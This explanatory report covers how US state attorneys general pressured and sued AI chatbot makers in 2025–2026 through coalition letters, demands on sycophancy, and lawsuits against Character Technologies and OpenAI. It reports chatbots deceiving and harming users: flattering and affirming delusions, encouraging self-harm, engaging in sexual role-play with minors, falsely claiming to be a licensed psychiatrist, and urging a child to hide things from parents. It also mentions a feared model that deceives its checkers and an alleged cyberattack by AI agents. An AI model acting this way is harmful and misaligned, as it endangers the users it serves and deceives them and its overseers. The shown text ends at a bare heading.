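# State attorneys general and AI risk in 2025

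## What can a state attorney general do to an AI company?

Each of the 50 US states has an attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who advises its government, represents it in court, and can investigate and sue companies on its behalf. In 2025, large bipartisan groups of attorneys general warned and investigated the makers of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots over harm to children. Separately, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions on the restructuring of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so the attorneys general used existing powers, which were decades old or, in the case of powers over charities, centuries old.

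### The office

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to Ballotpedia's *What are the responsibilities of state attorneys general?* Governors appoint five more, the legislature picks Maine's, and the state supreme court picks Tennessee's. The US Attorney General is a separate officer, a cabinet member who runs the federal Department of Justice. The president can dismiss the US Attorney General but has no authority over state attorneys general, who answer to voters or officials in their own states.

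A state attorney general represents the state's agencies and legislature and, more loosely, the public interest. People hurt by a chatbot are not the office's clients. The office can ask a court to make a company repay consumers, but *Consumer Protection 101*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), makes clear that the office does not act as their lawyer. A family that wants damages for a death has to bring its own case.

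Only the attorneys general of Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island can prosecute all crimes under state law, according to NAAG's *Powers and Duties*, and elsewhere the office may have little criminal jurisdiction. An AI company therefore faces mostly civil consequences: penalties, court orders, and the publication of its internal documents.

The office also differs from a regulator. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes rules for whole industries and decides whether a new drug may go on sale. An attorney general generally has no such powers, and companies do not need an attorney general's permission to release a model. The office acts case by case, usually after something has gone wrong, and must persuade a judge if the company resists. But it can act against far more kinds of business than most regulators can, because the laws it enforces cover nearly all of them.

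### Two powers older than AI

Every state has a consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices that its attorney general can enforce, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*. These laws cover kinds of conduct and mostly don't specify products. If a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old when its own tests suggest otherwise, it has made a misleading claim, even if the legislature had never heard of chatbots. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued two advisories along these lines in January 2025, one of them for health care. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025) quotes him as saying that the state's economy "is not the wild west". The general advisory created no new duties. It pointed to existing laws, including California's Unfair Competition Law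 and False Advertising Law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Attorney General’s Office adopted advisory on application of existing California laws*.

The remedies include injunctions, repayment to consumers and civil penalties. States often count penalties per violation, according to Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026). If a court counted each affected user as a violation, a modest statutory penalty would add up to a very large total for a product with millions of users.

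Attorneys general's other power is to supervise charities. English common law made the attorney general responsible for enforcing charitable trusts, and many American states inherited the arrangement. Starting with New Hampshire in 1943, states added statutes that require charities to register and report, according to NAAG's *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (2018). States oversee charities because a charity has no shareholders to sue its directors when they misuse its assets. Most attorneys general can pursue directors who breach their duties and can dissolve the organisation. NAAG's *Charities Regulation 101* also describes settlements that require periodic reports or compliance monitoring, and their reviews of deals in which a nonprofit, typically a hospital, sells its assets to a for-profit company.

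Attorneys general have authority over OpenAI through their power to oversee charities, because a nonprofit sits at the top of its structure. That power gives them no comparable authority over Meta or Google. Where it applies, it goes deeper than consumer protection law because it concerns who governs the organisation and for what purpose, and an attorney general can raise those questions before any customer has complained.

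### From public letter to court order

Attorneys general usually start pressuring a company with a public letter. In August 2025 NAAG sent one about chatbots and children to OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and other companies on behalf of 44 attorneys general, and acknowledged in its announcement that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action. A letter can't compel a company to act, but it puts managers on notice, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance later, and it shows them how many states might sue. Companies sometimes do what a letter asks. In 2021 Facebook gave up Instagram Kids, a planned version of the app for children, after a coalition asked it to. NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions* credits the efforts of federal partners as well as the letter.

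Many attorneys general can use an investigative subpoena, which some states call a civil investigative demand, to compel a company to provide documents, written answers and sworn statements before they file a lawsuit (Stempson, *Consumer Protection*, 2018). A private plaintiff usually gets internal documents only after suing. For an AI company, the demand might cover safety tests, complaint logs, or emails about a launch. The subpoena cannot make the company change its product or pay anyone, and it is not a finding of wrongdoing. In practice, lawyers for the two sides negotiate its scope. NAAG's spring 2026 consumer protection conference held a panel on these negotiations, according to Kelley Drye's *2026 NAAG Spring Consumer Protection Conference* (2026).

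Recipients of an attorney general's demand for information gained a new way to resist in April 2026. Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* reports that the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit, could challenge the New Jersey attorney general's demand for donor information in federal court. It could do this even though no state court had yet ordered it to comply. King & Spalding's *The Supreme Court Just Gave Subpoena Targets More Options* describes the ruling as most useful against demands that burden speech, association or other federally protected rights. An AI company would have to show such a burden, and a demand for safety test results looks like a weaker basis for that than a demand for donor information.

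If the investigation finds enough evidence, the attorney general can sue. The company must then answer in court and hand over more evidence, and at the end a judge decides whether to order it to stop a practice and pay money. Unless the court grants an early injunction, the company can continue the practice in the meantime. The case rests on one state's law, but it can still affect what the company does elsewhere, because a company with a single national product may not want to make 50 versions of it. After attorneys general pursued food makers such as Kellogg and Nabisco over health claims in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the companies agreed to change their advertising nationwide.

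Most of the important precedents ended in settlements, which bind only those who sign them. The consequences of breaking a settlement depend on its form. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, the company makes promises without the state filing a complaint against it. If the company breaks them, Stempson writes, the breach typically counts as initial evidence that it violated the consumer protection law, but the state must still bring a case. A consent decree comes with a complaint and a court order, and a company that violates it can face an action for contempt. Both forms can impose extensive requirements on a business. After a data breach that affected nearly 150 million people, the credit bureau Equifax agreed with 50 attorneys general to set up a $425 million fund for consumers, pay the states $175 million, and reorganise its data security team.

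### How attorneys general act together

Few states could take on a large AI company alone. In 2018, by Stempson's account, attorney general offices had consumer protection staffs of two to 45 people. To pool their resources, attorneys general form multistate coalitions that sign letters, investigate or sue together. These coalitions have no official minimum size. A few lead states and an executive committee do most of the work, while the other participants contribute their names, their own state laws and some staff time. According to NAAG's 2021 figures, coalitions had been reaching about 25 to 35 consumer protection settlements a year.

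NAAG grew out of a 1907 meeting in St. Louis, where attorneys general discussed how to cooperate on antitrust issues involving the Standard Oil Company. Its 56 members are now the attorneys general of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. NAAG passes information between their offices and often serves as the central contact in a joint case, but its members keep the powers to subpoena and sue under state law. It also trains and briefs their staff. For example, the August 2026 issue of its *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026) summarised a Stanford study in which 11 chatbots affirmed users' actions substantially more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or illegality.

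A NAAG joint letter needs a co-sponsor from each party before it can circulate, and at least 36 signatures before it becomes the association's policy, according to Toth (2018), in *The National Association of Attorneys General*. Because every circulated letter must have support from both parties, the number of signatures is better evidence of agreement than the label "bipartisan". Attorneys general also work together outside NAAG. The Attorney General Alliance, a separate group, announced a bipartisan AI task force in November 2025, according to Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*.

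### The tobacco settlement of 1998

The tobacco settlement is the largest joint action attorneys general have ever taken, and it is a precedent for people who hope for a similar reckoning with AI companies. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general sued the cigarette makers to recover the state's spending on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Greenwold (2019) notes in *Lessons from the Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement of 1998* that the industry had never lost a lawsuit brought by a smoker. The states sued on different grounds from the smokers, including consumer fraud, antitrust conspiracy and racketeering, and in 1996 they obtained a large amount of documentary evidence. By the summer of 1997, 40 states had sued.

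The two sides then took a plan to Congress. According to *Tobacco* (Hering 2018), the industry would have paid $368 billion over 25 years in exchange for immunity from class actions. The resulting bill raised the sum to $516 billion and removed the immunity, but it failed. So the attorneys general settled without Congress. In November 1998, 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already made their own deals.

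According to the Prevent Coalition's summary, the companies agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years, and the payments continue after that. They also agreed to stop targeting young people, using cartoons in advertising, renting billboards, paying to have cigarettes appear in films, and opposing certain laws against youth smoking. The agreement disbanded the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, and put the documents from the lawsuits on a public website. A legislature would have had trouble imposing some of this. NAAG's *The Master Settlement Agreement* explains that the contract's terms are in some ways broader than the FDA's later authority over tobacco, and that constitutional defences do not apply to them.

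Regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. The settlement payments raised the price of cigarettes, but taxes, smoking bans and federal regulation also contributed to the decline.

Several of the conditions behind the tobacco settlement are missing with AI. In the 1990s, the states could calculate how much smoking-related diseases had cost them through Medicaid. No state has a comparable figure for chatbots. Time may be the bigger problem. Four and a half years passed between the first tobacco lawsuit and the settlement, but cigarettes changed little between 1994 and 1998. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a settlement about one model's behaviour could easily arrive after the company has retired it. The tobacco rules were also easier to check, since anyone can see a billboard, while someone competent has to test a model to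 find out whether it still encourages self-harm or hides what it is doing.

### User harm, catastrophic risk and three tests

The tobacco cases also concerned injuries that had already happened, while much of AI safety research concerns harms that have not. User harm means injury to people who use an AI product, such as when a chatbot draws a child into sexualised conversation or encourages a suicidal person to end their life. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from advanced AI, including systems that act outside human control. Consumer protection law suits user harm much better because it deals with business practices that mislead or hurt consumers. The victims of a catastrophe may never have used the product, and before the event there are no victims. An attorney general could still act on a false claim about safety testing, which may be deceptive before anyone is harmed, or hold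 a charity's directors to a charitable purpose that includes safety.

Some problems, such as sycophancy, concern both attorneys general and alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. A sycophantic chatbot puts flattering or agreeing with the user ahead of truth or safety, which can hurt the user. In a December 2025 letter, attorneys general attributed sycophantic answers to models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Alignment researchers worry that a more capable system trained this way could also learn to deceive the people who check its work.

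Whether attorneys general became a source of AI safety pressure depends on three tests. One is whether the pressure addressed risks that safety researchers worry about. Action against sexualised chats with minors can be entirely justified and still do nothing about loss of control over AI systems, unless the remedy, such as an outside test before release, addresses both problems.

Another test is whether companies changed what they did, such as by altering a product or giving a safety committee a new power. A change counts only if there is some reason to think the company would not have made it anyway, which can be hard to establish, as with Instagram Kids. Signatures, subpoenas and headlines do not count.

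The tobacco settlement is evidence that state pressure can work when Congress fails to act, but not that it can work against federal policy. Preemption is a harder obstacle than inaction, because Congress could use it to override some of the state laws that attorneys general enforce. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports that in 2025 attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia urged congressional leaders not to block state AI laws, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were calling for national standards in place of a state-by-state patchwork.

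## What did the attorneys general demand of chatbot makers in 2025?

Large coalitions of attorneys general wrote to chatbot makers three times in 2025. In May they questioned only Meta. In August they warned 13 companies not to sexualise children. In December they sent the same companies a list of 16 safeguards, including some on how companies train and test their models. None of the letters was legally binding.

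### The May letter to Meta

On 27 May 2025 attorneys general from 28 states wrote to Meta's chief legal officer about Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A month earlier the Wall Street Journal had reported that the assistant took part in sexual role-play with users who identified as children. In one of the newspaper's tests, a persona with the voice of the wrestler John Cena began a sexual scenario with a user posing as a 14-year-old girl. Adults could also role-play with personas that presented themselves as children.

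In its letter (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025), the coalition noted that Meta had assured parents the assistant was appropriate for all ages, but that its guide for parents did not mention romantic role-play. A discrepancy like that can support a deception case. The attorneys general also cited reports that Meta had deliberately loosened the assistant's limits despite warnings from its own staff.

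They asked Meta whether it had removed guardrails against sexual role-play, whether such role-play was still available to minors or with childlike personas, and whether Meta intended to stop it. They wanted answers by 10 June, but Meta does not appear to have published any.

### The leaked rules and the August letter

Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) prompted the August letter. Jeff Horwitz, who reported it and had also written the Wall Street Journal's story, had seen Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who built and trained the bots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe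 a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and contradicted Meta's policies, which he acknowledged the company had enforced inconsistently. Meta declined to share the revised document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the passages.

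The written rules were more damaging to Meta than the test conversations, because a company can call a bad conversation a malfunction, but it is much harder to explain away rules its own lawyers approved. In *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that in this case the people running a company had adopted guidelines that authorised grooming.

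Skrmetti led the letter of 25 August with fellow attorneys general Alan Wilson of South Carolina, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Kwame Raoul of Illinois. The 44 signers came from 42 states and two territories. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published the letter, which is addressed to 13 companies. Eight are broad technology or AI companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity AI and xAI. The others, Character Technologies, Chai AI, Luka, Nomi AI and Replika, are known for chatbots that play characters or act as companions. Some published counts are lower because their lists are incomplete. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* counted 11 recipients, and the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL LEADS 44 STATES* (2025) listed 12.

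In a strongly worded letter, the attorneys general told companies to err on the side of child safety and see children "through the eyes of a parent", but they asked for few concrete changes. They posed no questions, required no specific tests and set no deadline. They clearly prohibited only sexualised conversations with children, although they also mentioned lawsuits alleging that chatbots had steered one teenager toward suicide and suggested to another that he should kill his parents.

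The attorneys general also made broader threats. They promised to use "every facet" of their authority and wrote that some of the reported conduct appeared to violate their criminal laws. They argued that if an act would be a crime for a human, a company could not excuse it by saying that a machine had done it. They also admitted that government had moved too slowly on social media. But their closing warning was to companies that "knowingly" harm children, so a company whose model flirts with a child in breach of company rules could defend itself by saying that it did not know.

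Eleven days later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had separate powers over OpenAI as a nonprofit, wrote to the company about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025).

### December: chatbots that agree too much

The next letter to the industry is dated 9 December 2025 and became public a day later. Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, Matthew Platkin of New Jersey, JB McCuskey of West Virginia and Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts led the 42 signers, who came from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They wrote to the same 13 companies, this time addressing their legal representatives instead of their chief executives.

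The demands concerned "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Attorneys general had used the same phrase two weeks earlier, when they urged Congress not to block state AI laws (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). In the text published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), sycophantic outputs include flattery and answers that validate users' doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse. Delusional outputs are false or likely to mislead, and include those in which the chatbot poses as a person. This definition is broad enough to cover giving the wrong year for a battle, so several of the demands depend on the qualifier "potentially harmful", which the letter does not define.

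The attorneys general listed five incidents in which reports had implicated chatbots, with six deaths between them:

- a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who died after a Meta chatbot invited him to New York;
- a 35-year-old man from Florida who died in an encounter with police;
- a 56-year-old man from Connecticut who killed his 83-year-old mother and himself;
- a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide;
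- a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide.

The attorneys general also cited cases of domestic violence, poisoning and hospitalisation for psychosis. Four of the six dead were adults, so the letter went well beyond August's theme of child protection. The Connecticut case shows most clearly what the attorneys general meant by sycophancy. The mother's family has sued OpenAI, alleging, according to Inside Investigator, that ChatGPT agreed with the man that people were trying to assassinate him and that he was under surveillance.

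The letter's evidence is uneven. The attorneys general relied mainly on news reports, along with a court order and a medical case report, and they wrote that chatbots were "implicated" in the deaths, a weaker claim than saying chatbots caused them. They also gave ten examples of disturbing conversations with children. In one, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. Eight of the ten come from one report by ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group, on children's accounts at Character.AI, the main product of Character Technologies. The attorneys general said many of their offices had received similar complaints, but they published none of them. The letter contains hardly any evidence about the products of companies such as Anthropic or Apple.

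### How the attorneys general explained the problem

The coalition blamed sycophancy partly on how companies train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, even when the user is wrong. The attorneys general cited research on this effect by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, as well as a May 2025 OpenAI post about the company's own problems with sycophancy. They also warned against giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

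Elsewhere in the letter, the attorneys general called sycophancy a "dark pattern", a term for design that manipulates people or undermines their ability to choose. This fits poorly with the account of training, in which sycophancy is an accident. If it is an accident, the natural legal claims are that the product is defective or that the company failed to warn users. If a company keeps the flattery because it brings users back, that looks more like an unfair business practice, and internal emails about user retention would become important evidence. The attorneys general did not choose between the two accounts, and had little reason to before an investigation.

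The attorneys general named four kinds of state law that the companies might be violating: duties to warn users of risks, rules against selling defective products, bans on unfair or deceptive practices, and protections for children's privacy online. They also cited newer Maryland and Vermont laws on children's use of online services. Maryland's law requires companies to assess the impact of their products.

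The attorneys general also suggested that developers could be held criminally accountable when a chatbot encourages someone to commit a crime, coerces someone into suicide or gives mental health advice without a licence, all of which are crimes in many states. Such cases would be hard to win, because crimes of encouragement usually require intent, and a prosecutor would have to show that the company had that intent when its model wrote the words. Even civil liability was unsettled. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, told Reuters that producing troubling material is different from letting a user post it, but that "legally we don't have the answers yet".

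### The 16 demands

The table groups the 16 demands by the part of a company's work that they concern.

| Area | What the attorneys general wanted companies to do |
|---|---|
| Training | Write policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, and teach them to everyone who provides human feedback. Report publicly on datasets, their sources, and where models could show bias, sycophancy or delusions. |
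| Testing and release | Run reasonable safety tests before offering a model to the public. Commit publicly to releasing the results before launch. |
| Outside scrutiny | Accept independent audits that state and federal regulators can review. Share regular child-safety assessments with auditors and regulators. Let outsiders test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. |
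| Management | Separate decisions about model safety from the pursuit of revenue. Name the executives responsible, and tie performance measures for staff and leaders to safety. Protect employees and contractors who raise concerns, and provide clear channels for complaints. |
| After release | Log incidents publicly, publish response times and complaint statistics, and disclose what changed in training and evaluation. Notify users who saw potentially harmful outputs. Recall products whose dangerous outputs the company cannot stem. Publish a protocol for alerting parents, police or mental health professionals. |
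| The product itself | Keep a warning permanently on the screen where users type. Adopt policies against dark patterns. Stop illegal outputs to children's accounts that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents. Match conversations to the user's age. |

Letting outside groups test models before release and publish the results without the company's permission is probably the most valuable demand for AI safety. A company that tests its own model can choose the tests and withhold embarrassing results. Outside testing removes much of that control, and the attorneys general also asked companies not to retaliate against the testers. Protecting employees who raise concerns helps in a similar way, since they may know about problems that the published results leave out.

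Other demands would be hard to carry out. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The attorneys general also demanded training for everyone who provides human feedback. A company can train the contractors it pays to rate answers, but this would do much less about the thumbs-up button, which the attorneys general had singled out as a source of sycophancy, because ordinary users press it.

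The coalition also left the standard for testing vague. Tests had to be "reasonable and appropriate", but the coalition did not specify a benchmark, an acceptable failure rate or anyone outside the company who could stop a launch. A company could run a weak test, publish the result, release the model and still argue that it had done what the attorneys general asked.

In a paper dated 3 November, Georgetown Law (2025) had already proposed similar product safeguards, governance measures, independent audits and public disclosure to reduce sycophancy. The paper cited the August letter as a sign that states did not trust the industry to police itself. It is unknown whether the attorneys general drew on the paper.

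### From banned content to company procedure

Judging by the text of their two letters, the attorneys general mostly moved between August and December from banning a kind of content to governing how companies train, test and release models. Only two of the December demands, on illegal outputs to children's accounts and on matching conversations to age, directly limit what a chatbot may say. The demand on dark patterns comes close, but it asks for policies. Most of the others concern how a company makes decisions, checks its products, or informs the public.

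The coalition also broadened its threat. In August it had aimed its warning at companies that knowingly harm children. In December it wrote that companies could be liable for failing to prevent harmful outputs during training and testing, or for failing to take remedial action after release. It also made companies responsible for continued monitoring. Under that standard, a company would be in a worse position if it never looked for a problem than if it looked and found one.

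The contrast between the August and December letters is easy to exaggerate. The August letter was partly about procedure, because it responded to a scandal over rules that Meta's staff had approved. The December demands focused much more on testing, management and disclosure than on training. The attorneys general criticised RLHF but did not ask companies to use less of it or to stop rewarding user approval. They asked for policies, instruction for raters, and reports on data.

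No company had to obey the letter, so "governing" is also too strong a word for it. The list is best read as a draft of what the attorneys general might seek in a settlement. They also considered these measures reasonable care, and a company that ignored them might later have to explain why it had not taken fairly ordinary precautions.

### The states that did not sign

Twelve states did not sign the December letter, though Connecticut Attorney General William Tong described it as the consensus of "nearly every attorney general" in the country. They were California and Texas, the two most populous states, along with Arizona, Georgia, Indiana, Kansas, Maine, Nebraska, North Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee and Wisconsin. Tennessee and North Carolina had helped lead the August letter, but neither publicly explained why it did not sign the December one.

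Texas, Michigan, Alabama, Kansas, Maryland, Montana, Oregon and Wisconsin did not sign the August letter. Texas had already shown concern about the problem by signing the May letter to Meta. According to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*, it also opened its own investigation on 18 August, a week before the coalition wrote. Texas does not seem to have explained why it didn't sign, but it may have seen little to gain from a joint warning once its own investigation had begun.

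California's absence in December is harder to interpret, since its attorney general had signed in August. His October agreement with OpenAI might have made him reluctant to join a new attack on the company, though Delaware's attorney general also agreed on conditions with OpenAI that month and still signed in December. California may prefer to act alone. According to Mondaq's *35 State AGs Don't Grok XAI, Issue Letter Of Concern*, it also did not sign a letter that 35 attorneys general sent xAI in January 2026 about sexual images made with the company's chatbot Grok, and conducted its own investigation instead.

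Thirty-three states signed both letters to the industry. Not signing is weak evidence that a state is unwilling to act. Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska did not sign the December 2025 letter but were among the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

### What the companies answered

The August letter did not ask for a reply, but Replika told 404 Media that it shared the attorneys general's commitment to protecting children, had designed its app only for adults, and enforced age limits when people signed up. Meta did not immediately respond to the outlet.

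In December the attorneys general gave each company a little over five weeks, until 16 January 2026, to confirm that it would adopt the safeguards. They also asked the companies to meet with the Pennsylvania and New Jersey offices, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). OpenAI told the Epoch Times that it was reviewing the letter, shared the attorneys general's concerns and was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress, but its statement accepted none of the 16 demands. Friedman adds that Microsoft declined to comment, and that Google and Character Technologies had not responded when the article appeared.

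Neither the companies nor the attorneys general appear to have made public any written replies to the letter, which were due in January. Companies may still have answered, since the coalition had asked them to email their responses to government staff in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, whose offices had not promised to publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which companies agreed to audits, which refused and which ignored the letter. The attorneys general set up no public record of which companies had complied, although they had demanded public incident logs and test results.

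By the time of the January letter about Grok, xAI had met a group of attorneys general, but the meeting concerned sexual images, and nothing indicates that xAI accepted the December list. In February 2026, the South Korean newspaper Kookmin Ilbo reported in *“아이들을 기니피그 삼지 말라” 美 42개 주 법무장관의 경고* that the attorneys general were checking what individual companies had done and asking for more, but it named no company that had made a commitment. Companies may have changed their products without announcing a commitment.

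The letters were also a step toward legal action, which can take years to follow. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*, 37 attorneys general wrote to insurance companies about the opioid crisis in 2017. One of those states, West Virginia, did not sue UnitedHealth over seemingly related conduct until the week of the December 2025 letter. Attorneys general moved faster on chatbots. By June 2026, a coalition of 42 was investigating OpenAI, and New York had subpoenaed the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). West Virginia sued OpenAI that October, ten months after its attorney general helped lead the December letter.

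## Which investigations and lawsuits followed, and on what legal grounds?

By early December 2026 at least 12 states had sued OpenAI, and several had sued Character Technologies. Most relied on consumer protection law and added older claims such as negligence or public nuisance. None of the cases appears to have reached trial. The most informative rulings so far come from a private lawsuit and from state cases against social media companies.

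### Texas, Utah and the first inquiries

Texas began with investigative subpoenas, which Attorney General Ken Paxton served on the companies behind Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots, on 18 August 2025. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children*, he suspected two kinds of deception: chatbots had posed as licensed therapists and invented qualifications, and they had promised confidentiality although the terms of service allowed the companies to log conversations and use them for targeted advertising.

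Texas had been investigating Character.AI since December 2024, before any of the coalition letters, under its Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, which requires some online services to give parents control over children's accounts. In October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI over a chatbot, although Paxton's August 2025 announcement had not named the company.

In June 2025, Utah sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat. Most of the complaint concerned features that Utah considered addictive for children, but it also alleged that My AI, the app's built-in chatbot, had given minors harmful advice. Because the case was mainly about social media, Kentucky could still describe itself as the first state to sue an AI chatbot company when it sued Character Technologies seven months later, as LEX 18's *Kentucky becomes first state to sue AI chatbot company* reports.

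Inquiries in January 2026 examined non-consensual sexual images made with Grok. California opened an investigation and two days later sent xAI a letter telling it to stop creating and distributing the images. Consumer protection law is awkward to apply in such cases because the person harmed might never have used Grok or read xAI's advertising. Laws on intimate images and child sexual abuse material fit better.

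### The suits against Character Technologies

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, alleging that it had encouraged suicide and self-injury, exposed children to sexual content and given them mental health advice without professional qualifications. WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports that he relied on the state's consumer protection and data protection laws, among others, and asked for $2,000 per count and a court order against further deception. The company replied that it had already stopped users under 18 in the US from holding open-ended chats and had been talking to Coleman's office for months.

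Kentucky had blacked out many of its specific allegations, but on 7 October 2026 it filed an unredacted version with examples from the previous year. One chatbot told a user who felt bad about their appearance to starve for a week or two, and another suggested to someone considering self-harm that they cut themselves in different places. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that it is unclear how these chats came about. If investigators wrote the prompts, the chats show what the product could do but not that it injured anyone in Kentucky. A user's email to the company's help centre in March 2025 may be more useful to the state because it is evidence that the company had been warned. The user reported that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

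Pennsylvania followed in May, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and had supplied a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The case is narrower than Kentucky's and probably easier to prove, because the state can check the number against its own records and does not have to show how the conversation affected anyone's mental health.

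### The suits against OpenAI

Florida's case arose from a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and injured six others. Prosecutors later read the ChatGPT conversations of the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, and the state opened a criminal investigation. That investigation was still under way on 1 June 2026, when Florida filed a civil suit against OpenAI and, personally, its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes a complaint that also covers suicide, addiction, children's data and false assurances of safety.

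OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one count depended on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and that this made the whole case a federal matter. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that Florida called the move "preposterous" and accused the company of stalling. In mid-September, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that the federal judge had returned the case. The move had delayed the case by about ten weeks. At the end of September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, restrict the development of new models. No ruling on that request has been reported.

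New York served the 42-member coalition's subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June, but according to Tom's Hardware, no member had filed a complaint as of late August.

On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, but that each state sued in its own courts under its own law. Sharing lawyers and text saves the states work, while OpenAI has to defend eight separate cases. A ruling against Idaho would not bind a judge in Iowa, though OpenAI's lawyers would certainly cite it there.

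The eight states alleged that OpenAI had promoted ChatGPT as safe while it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) adds that some of the states want the company to delete data it collected unlawfully from minors. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them.

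Three large states followed with lawsuits within five weeks, two of them over harm to users. Texas asked a court to bar minors in the state from using ChatGPT, require independent safety reviews of new models, and hold Altman personally liable, according to Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*. Oregon's suit seeks the most money, $2 billion, according to Konnath's (2026) same-day report, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*. California's suit concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents.

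| State | Filed in 2026 | Court | Main legal grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Highlands County | Consumer protection, children's privacy, negligence, defective product, fraud, public nuisance |
| Eight states | 14 October | One court in each state | Consumer protection, public nuisance; privacy law in some |
| Texas | 23 October | Collin County | Consumer protection, SCOPE Act |
| California | 16 November | San Francisco | Unfair competition, public nuisance |
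| Oregon | 17 November | Multnomah County | Consumer protection, negligence, unjust enrichment, public nuisance |

Oregon claims an injury of at least $2.035 billion. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), the figure is based on the number of children in the state who use ChatGPT or have access to it. This is a weak basis for damages because access alone does not injure a child. The state will have to prove the amount at trial.

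Oregon has better evidence on the product itself. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that rates media for families, tested OpenAI's version for teenagers with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In a quarter of cases, the chatbot offered no help, not even a hotline number. Texas also cites the group's research. OpenAI has disputed the method and argues that some of the tests may have taken place before parental controls were fully active, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. That could explain missing alerts to parents, but it is less clear how it would explain a missing hotline number.

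### What a state has to prove

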